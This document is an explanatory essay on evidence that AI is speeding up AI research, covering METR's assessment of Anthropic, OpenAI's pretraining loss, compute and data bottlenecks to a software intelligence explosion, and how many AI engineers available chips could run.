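The loop directly speeds up improvements in AI models, but perhaps in only some of their abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skill of improving algorithms from the broader abilities that other work requires. Changes to training code are easier to score than many design decisions in ordinary software, so AI research could accelerate while models' ability to do ordinary software engineering improves more slowly.

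Even if models improve quickly, companies need electricity and chips to run them, and people have to approve their use. Better AI might help to design a power station or prepare a security review, but construction and approval still take time. Suppose models make three years of progress during 2028, so that the AI expected at the end of 2030 arrives two years early. A bank that needs two years to adopt it could finish at the end of 2030 instead of 2032. If the bank also depends on a data centre that won't have power until 2032, the faster research won't help it adopt the AI sooner. Once the AI is running, the bank's managers still have to decide whether to employ fewer engineers or order more software.

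## Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

Most of what outsiders know about AI's part in AI research comes from the companies that do the research. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR placed the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

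They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of the number and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. They also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up its competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the case on trust. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter either, because METR says much of it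 had several plausible interpretations.

### What METR measured

The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had been climbing in roughly a straight line, so METR compared the slope before and after October 2025. For each result, the last column of the table shows when a milestone three years away at the old pace would arrive if the new pace continued.

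| METR's analysis | Pace compared with before | Time for three years of old progress |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9x | 19 months |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5x to 2.8x | 13 to 24 months |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1x to 2.9x | 12 to 33 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x | 26 months |

METR offers two interpretations of the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide.

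Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Mowshowitz argues that their scores rule out an explanation the public models alone would allow, that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise continued as before. A jump may still be part of the explanation. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a one-off jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. On that reading, progress has sped up by less than the headline figure, and some of the gain won't repeat.

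All of this evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI was already improving fastest. Progress on OpenAI's internal research tasks was much slower than on METR's tests, so the pace of improvement on the index could double while the date when AI can do the rest of an engineer's job changes much less.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's 80% is a judgement about the current acceleration, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR thinks other factors probably also contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause today. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

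Some of the reasoning is public. METR looked at how much computing power Anthropic uses to train its models and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. In the interviews, researchers said AI helped them try many more ideas at once, but not all of them credited AI with the acceleration. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

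After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because it began training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did, rather than because AI was helping with the research. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced them, and coding agents weren't good enough then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. If AI's help had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as originally, but each company has sped up only once, by a factor of about two.

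This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when all developers are included, since the earlier period then already contains OpenAI's faster trend. Anthropic's faster trend has lasted for a year, but that doesn't point to AI as the cause, because OpenAI's also lasted and it began without help from agents. This holds even if METR's 80% is about why progress is still fast, whatever started it. The published index can't distinguish between the two explanations, though the redacted evidence might.

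### Faster progress needs much faster researchers

Eighty per cent of a rise from 1x to 1.9x is 0.72, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project based its November forecast on this figure. Cotra explains why Anthropic's researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than that.

Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute, and researchers mainly speed up the first. If software accounted for a share w of earlier progress and growth in training compute hasn't changed, then a total pace of m requires software to improve at

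(m − (1 − w)) / w

times its old pace. To double total progress, software has to improve 3 times as fast if it used to supply half the progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and their research compute matter about equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If research compute stays on its previous path, researchers must work 9 times as fast to make software improve 3 times as fast. After allowing for the easy ideas running out sooner, she estimates that doubling the pace requires a speedup of roughly 10x. She calls the number very uncertain, but it is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

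It is far from the 1.5x to 2.5x that the growth in Anthropic's code supports for the first half of the year. AI's help may have grown quickly since then, or something else may have contributed. Research compute is the obvious candidate, because METR's published conclusion rules out only *training* compute.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI lets researchers produce three times as many ideas, a sensible company also gives them more chips for experiments, because otherwise the ideas will sit in a queue. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both rise by the same factor, the formula attributes 55% of the gain to labour and 45% to compute. Applied to METR's 80%, this gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with the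 remaining 20% unexplained. One researcher METR interviewed said that ideas and compute now limited the work, and that code no longer did.

The next table shows how much this matters. It follows Cotra in weighting labour and research compute equally, assumes that software used to supply half of all progress, and leaves out her allowance for harder ideas:

| Pace of progress to explain | Software progress needed | Researchers' speed-up if research compute stays on its old path | Researchers' speed-up if research compute rises by the same factor |
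|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x | 1.6x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x | 2.4x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x | 3x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x | 5x |

If researchers also had more compute, they would need to be only 2.4 times as fast to reach a 1.7-fold pace, which no longer conflicts with the code count. This makes Tadepalli's account attractive, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic gave its researchers that many more chips.

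Tadepalli acknowledges that the even scaling rests on a weak assumption, that each extra chip costs the same as the last. In reality, a company has to buy scarce chips or take them away from customers and training runs. If the cost rose steeply enough, about 2.5-fold with every doubling, Anthropic would have added far fewer chips, and the full 80% would be attributable to AI.

The two ways of dividing the credit are also useful for different questions. AI was necessary for nearly all of Tadepalli's 80%, because the extra experiments wouldn't have been worth running without it. But if chips supplied almost half of that 80%, progress can keep accelerating only while the company can find more chips.

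### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic had published a lower figure before METR's assessment. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

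The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects such a pace and AI, rather than more computing power or other inputs, is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

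On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in its amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it wasn't relying on what it had observed from current models. The statement therefore doesn't confirm Cotra's view that the observed pace had already crossed the threshold. It is a forecast by people who can see the redacted data, and it can't separate the effect of AI from that of chips or money any better than those data can. Companies also have good reason to disclose risks early in legal filings.

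Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more direct measure of AI's contribution. It tracks how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and where its computing power goes. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More chips for experiments or more staff wouldn't by themselves produce that change. Better models are the natural explanation, although money also helps because the company has to pay to run the agents.

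The 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude's share had taken no human time and staff had done everything else at their old speed, they would have finished their work only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. A speed-up of 6x or 10x would have to come mostly from the other 74%, where people direct Claude more closely. Claude-led work also does little to explain why the index sped up from October 2025, because Claude was still leading almost nothing four months later. AI could have contributed as an assistant during those months, or, as METR suspects, other factors may have mattered more at first.

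### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Evidence from a second company arrived on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well its models predict text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one gives the model a piece of text, looks up the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all the tokens, so lower is better. A loss of L means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−L:

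| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which had been kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

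This doesn't mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over roughly the same period, the time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 3.6 hours for GPT-5, because OpenAI made its gains in the later stages of training. The old slope is therefore a very low base for comparison. OpenAI also says it had little text to test on, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. One possible cause is the change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens.

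If the bend is real, more computing power is at least as likely an explanation as AI. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing power used in training, which OpenAI didn't publish. Size alone can lower the loss. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. Greenblatt had expected a substantial increase in training compute in 2026, mostly for pretraining, according to Redwood Research. Frontier companies had the money for such an increase. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a post on Benjamin Todd's blog, calculates that their revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 when the post appeared.

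The timing is evidence against AI having started the speedup, because a model released in February 2026 depends on research from months earlier, when agents were much weaker. Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that he doesn't think it has happened yet. OpenAI's record is decent evidence that a second company sped up in 2026, but weak evidence that AI was the reason.

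### No clear bottleneck for the coming year

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next twelve months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle and no significant shortage of computing power for experiments. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check which ones METR considered or how thoroughly it looked.

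This may matter more to forecasters than the doubling. A steady 2x pace halves the wait for a milestone, but a pace that keeps rising shortens it further. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Her argument also gives a reason for caution, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and AI's help must then keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

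Tadepalli offers a less dramatic reading of METR's finding. Anthropic may see no shortage of compute for experiments because it can give its researchers more whenever they need it. The bottleneck would then be cost, which is rising quickly. dprkay reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, three more doublings would bring it to $6,000 a day, or about $1.5 million per researcher in a working year.

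## Whether AI research can speed up without more chips

A company that automates its research needs chips to run the AI researchers and more chips to test their ideas. Researchers can rarely predict from theory alone whether a new training method will work, so they test it by training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model.

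The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that, without more chips, a company with a million AI researchers could not test most of their ideas right away. At first, the researchers can save computing power by stopping failed runs early and cutting waste. After that, progress on the same number of chips slows down because ideas get harder to find and each improvement needs more experiments than the last.

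### How far extra labour can go

Economists put the objection in a formula:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace at which AI software improves, L is research labour (human or AI), and K is research compute. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much labour matters relative to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other.

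Suppose labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of (1 − α)^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5 and σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2, so even infinitely many researchers could only double the pace. With σ at 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the ceiling is 16. If σ is 1 or more there is no ceiling. The table gives the pace for several values of σ, with α at 0.5 and no allowance for researchers duplicating each other's work:

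| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.7 | 1.38x | 2.4x | 4.5x | 5x |
| 0.8 | 1.39x | 2.7x | 8.3x | 16x |
| 0.9 | 1.40x | 2.9x | 17x | 512x |
| 1 | 1.41x | 3.2x | 32x | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47x | 4.6x | 330x | No ceiling |

The ceilings also depend on α. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, α is roughly labour's share of that budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With α at one third, the ceiling falls from 16x to 5x when σ is 0.8, and from 2x to 1.5x when σ is 0.5.

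The left-hand columns matter most for the date of the Automated Coder. Before AI can do all the coding, it may multiply research labour by a few times or perhaps ten, and at that level the difference between a σ of 0.7 and a σ of 1 has only a modest effect. The effect becomes large when AI supplies hundreds or thousands of times as much labour as people do. A shortage of research compute is therefore more likely to delay the milestones after the Automated Coder than the Automated Coder itself.

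### Two opposite answers from the same companies

For a long time the only estimates of σ came from other industries. The Epoch AI researchers who raised the objection cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, where the inputs are workers and equipment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

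Whitfill and Wu looked at how the companies responded as computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. They found a σ of 2.58, which would mean labour can easily replace compute and there is no ceiling.

They then tried a version in which researchers need a certain number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. If research compute and the largest run both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

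Both answers come from the fact that the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first version, compute had become cheaper, and the growing share is what one would expect if it could replace researchers. In the second, the companies were buying experiments, whose cost rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies that spend a growing share on something as its price rises probably can't do without it.

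Whitfill and Wu argue for the second version on the grounds that including the size of frontier models moved σ from 2.58 to about zero, which shouldn't have happened if size didn't matter. But a gap in the data affects the second version more. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying.

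Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, rather than a third as much. The two estimates presumably differ in what they count as research and what they count as training. An error that was constant over time wouldn't affect σ, but outsiders can't tell whether the error was constant.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the calculation in several ways:

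| Data or method | σ for all research compute | σ for frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correcting for other influences on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The second column stays near or below zero, while the first falls below 1 with compute prices calculated differently. A value of 0.89 would impose little limit in practice, because at equal weights it puts the ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace. The larger problem is the gap between the columns, which better statistics on the same 27 observations won't close.

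Later work hasn't settled the question either. In a paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu called their own earlier findings "inconclusive". In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence that compute, experiments or data would limit progress wasn't overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes it from an economic model and applies it to how well some research tasks can replace others.

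The value of σ also changes what the growth equation for the software loop requires for progress to keep accelerating. With σ below 1 and a fixed supply of experiments, research effort eventually stops rising, however good AI becomes. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off explosive progress. With σ at exactly 1 and equal weights, r (the returns to research effort) would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. The central estimates from historical data are lower, between 1.2 and 1.9.

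### Smaller experiments, better choices

Tom Davidson replied to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks σ for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates from other industries.

Some of Davidson's reasons concern the estimates themselves. In these studies, the ratio of labour to equipment typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could raise the ratio of labour to chips by a factor of thousands or more. Most of the studies also cover short periods. Over decades, σ comes out closer to 1 because firms find new ways to use plentiful labour. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

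Manufacturing studies also measure only the effect of hiring more workers, so they don't show what happens when workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. If that is right, better researchers could speed up progress beyond the fivefold limit for a σ of 0.7 without the company hiring anyone. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they show why estimates from manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

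Davidson's judgement about the ceiling itself is easier to dispute. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, because they could design much better experiments and optimise every piece of software. But he acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low ceiling, and nobody has observed anything close to such a situation.

*TasteVal* (2026) provides newer evidence on one of the improvements he has in mind, choosing which experiments to run. It compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, and estimates that each 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index improves AI's choices enough to double what experiments yield per chip. At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, that would be nearly a tenfold gain annually. In the AI Futures Project's model with Kokotajlo's inputs, better judgement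 alone makes progress ever faster in 51% of simulations. Using *TasteVal*'s estimate raises that share to 88%.

All this assumes that AI's judgement improves as quickly in frontier research as it does on the test. The paper also finds that people can still limit the loop. It can't sustain itself if a third of research spending goes to human researchers and more than about 30% goes to experiments.

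Davidson's most important argument is that the same number of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. Both labour and experiments then grow as software improves. If they grow equally fast, the condition for acceleration no longer depends on σ, because neither input falls behind the other.

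### Whether small experiments predict large ones

Sceptics reply that experiments at the scale of past models may not help to build future ones. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the largest training run also becomes more powerful, and a company can run no more experiments near that scale than before.

Some methods work much better at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains over older designs when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when it uses little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A lab that tested only on small models would therefore underrate some of its best ideas.

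Davidson gives two answers to this reply. The first is that researchers may learn to predict large results from ever smaller experiments, as they already do to some extent with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training. The second is that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. He says the reply implies that algorithmic progress should have slowed as a result, but it hasn't.

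That is a good argument against a σ near zero, since progress should then have fallen along with the number of experiments. It is a weaker argument against a moderate limit, because the research workforce grew quickly over the same period and some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may have come from larger training runs. If it did, past progress depended on growth in compute, which a software intelligence explosion would not have.

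Companies could also stop making their largest models bigger for a while and use better algorithms to achieve the same ability with less computing power. This would matter a great deal for software engineering once a model was good enough to do the job, because a company could run many more copies of it on the same chips.

Davidson himself thinks the objection may be partly right. He expects compute to matter little at first, but possibly a lot once software has improved by a few factors of ten. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. At the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, the roughly 17 doublings required would take more than six years.

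### Chips for the researchers themselves

Even if experiments required no compute, AI systems doing research would still need inference compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* studies this limit alone, leaving out experiments. When AI learns to do more kinds of research task, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work, so each task gets less compute. For progress to keep accelerating, AI must also need less compute to run at a given quality, which in effect adds researchers.

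In the paper's central estimates, the computing power needed for a fixed result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the research effort behind this grows about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the 1 required for progress to accelerate. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations, and when it doesn't, the usual reason is slow efficiency gains. According to the paper, the 49% should not be read as a probability, since the inputs come from noisy historical data. Knowing the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, so companies could help a lot by publishing it.

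### Data that nobody has collected yet

A company with enough chips could still lack training data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI progress. AI companies already use reinforcement learning to work around this limit in mathematics and coding, which should also work for parts of AI research.

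*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, examines how far this can go. Davidson, whom it interviews, expects automated researchers to find ways for AI to learn from much less data. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He thinks an AI that had learned to pick up law, games and drug discovery from simulated practice would need only a little real-world data to pick up other skills.

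Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the data doesn't exist, so learning from it more efficiently won't help. Running a huge computing cluster or coordinating dozens of research projects takes some knowledge that people have never written down. Even if every employee at the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks that it would take months to collect enough data to begin training and that the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to add several years.

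Companies that build practice environments for AI already face a smaller version of this problem. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, one such company, says the work depends on scarce human experts and warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". Spending more helps, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. But producing data also takes chips, perhaps 20% of AI companies' computing power by some guesses, so a company with a fixed supply of chips would have to use fewer for experiments.

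In software engineering, a shortage of data would matter most for design, where feedback is slow and companies rarely record why their engineers chose one option over another. The shortage is therefore unlikely to delay the Automated Coder by much, but it could leave people in charge of design for years afterwards. Davidson would reply that a good enough learner could work out most of the reasons for design choices from existing projects and their histories. Nobody has yet built such a learner, so his view and Reed's are both still guesses.

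### What would tell the views apart

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which an AI company randomly gives some teams more researchers and others more research compute. A cheaper version would use AI agents as the extra labour. The company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

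Asking about a doubling of labour probably wouldn't settle much. In the table above, it raises the pace to 1.33x if σ is 0.5 and to 1.47x if σ is 2.58, and no manager can estimate a team's progress precisely enough to tell those apart. With a hundred times the labour, the same formula gives 2x and 35x. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many agents while holding their chips for experiments fixed. If those teams soon had long queues of untested ideas and little extra progress, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics' view.

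A non-randomised version of this may already be happening. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though presumably from a very low base. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but Anthropic keeps adding chips for experiments, so this doesn't show what would happen if it stopped.

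A company could test whether frontier experiments are essential by ranking new methods using small models and then checking the ranking at full scale. Repeating the test every year would show whether the smallest reliable experiment is shrinking as a share of the largest training run. Davidson's view implies that this share will fall as AI gets better at designing experiments. If it stays the same, AI companies will need more chips for every further round of improvement, however many AI researchers they can run.

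## Chips, electricity and the cost of running AI engineers

AI companies need chips to make better models and to run the finished ones. If computing power for training and research grows more slowly, models that can do the rest of an engineer's job will arrive later. If there is too little computing power to run those models once they exist, companies can run fewer copies and will pay more for each.

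### The supply of chips

Researchers usually measure AI computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. In January 2026 the world's AI chips matched the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that this computing power tripled during 2025.

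Total AI computing power probably won't keep tripling every year, because chip sales are growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If that continues, the total will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. The data show a possible further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google's own chips show no such lull. The ones its partner Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those shipped the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

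The leading AI companies' computing power is growing faster than the world's total for AI, which can't continue forever. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports the same growth rate for Anthropic's spending on compute. If a company had a tenth of the world's AI chips (an invented share) and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need every AI chip in the world in about five years.

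Money is another constraint. Five large technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected a further 75% rise in 2026, according to its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. If spending kept rising by 75% a year, these companies would invest about $4 trillion from 2026 through 2028. That is roughly what the IEA expects all investors to put into data centres by 2030, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese report on the agency's November outlook. The two figures don't cover exactly the same spending, but the outlook clearly assumes much slower growth.

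### What slower growth would do to the dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a slowdown in computing power would affect METR's time horizon. In their model the horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve according to the same equation as in the software loop, with the same λ and β, except that E now stands for the compute used in experiments instead of research effort. If compute for experiments and for training grow in step, the model soon settles into a simple rule:

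growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%, which they estimate at about 0.45. The growth rate of compute is multiplied by a constant, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the horizon does too.

The researchers tested whether γ is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while the training compute varies. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, though it flattened slightly for the largest models. The researchers don't consider evidence from only two families decisive.

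The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth continues at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years rather than four, because more of the progress happens after the slowdown starts.

AI has improved much faster since then than the seven-month doubling they started from. At METR's latest pace, the one-month horizon at 50% arrives in mid-2027, before their slowdown begins. The table applies their rule to METR's November 2026 results, a horizon of one working week that doubles every 3.6 months, and assumes that the growth rate of compute drops in January 2028:

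| Target | No slowdown | Growth rate halves | Growth rate falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Working month, 80% | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 |
| Working year, 50% | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| Working year, 80% | Spring 2029 | Summer 2030 | Spring 2033 |
| Ten working years, 50% | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 |

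Halving the growth rate delays these targets by at most about a year and a half. Cutting it to a quarter can delay the hardest targets by nearly five years, and the others by less.

The model assumes that AI researchers can't make up for missing chips, so these delays are too long if they can. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth only "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute would then slow the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. Large numbers of AI researchers could reduce the slowdown much more if they can make progress without more experiments.

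The delays are too short if the flattening for the largest models is real. When Whitfill and colleagues included it, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. AI has since reached about a week on METR's newer tasks, so the estimate with flattening looks too pessimistic so far.

Nobody should add these delays to the AI Futures Project's dates, because its model already allows for slower growth in chips.

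### How many AI engineers the chips could run

The number of AI engineers that could run at once is roughly the number of chips times the tokens each produces per second, divided by the tokens per second that one agent uses. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides most of these figures. At the end of 2025, about 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips supplied roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch calculated how fast they could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model about as capable as GPT-5, and corrected the result using 111 real test runs. It assumed each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed people find acceptable.

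The answer depends heavily on how much the model has to read. For every token it writes, it has to consult everything in front of it, which for a coding agent includes files, test results and its own earlier steps. The last two columns divide Epoch's totals by 35 tokens a second, and then by the world's roughly 30 million software engineers:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Per chip | Agents at once | Agents per human engineer |
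|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (ordinary use) | 20 billion | 5,900 | 570 million | 19 |
| 25,000 (average coding request) | 6 billion | 1,800 | 170 million | 5.7 |
| 128,000 (long coding session) | 500 million | 150 | 14 million | 0.5 |

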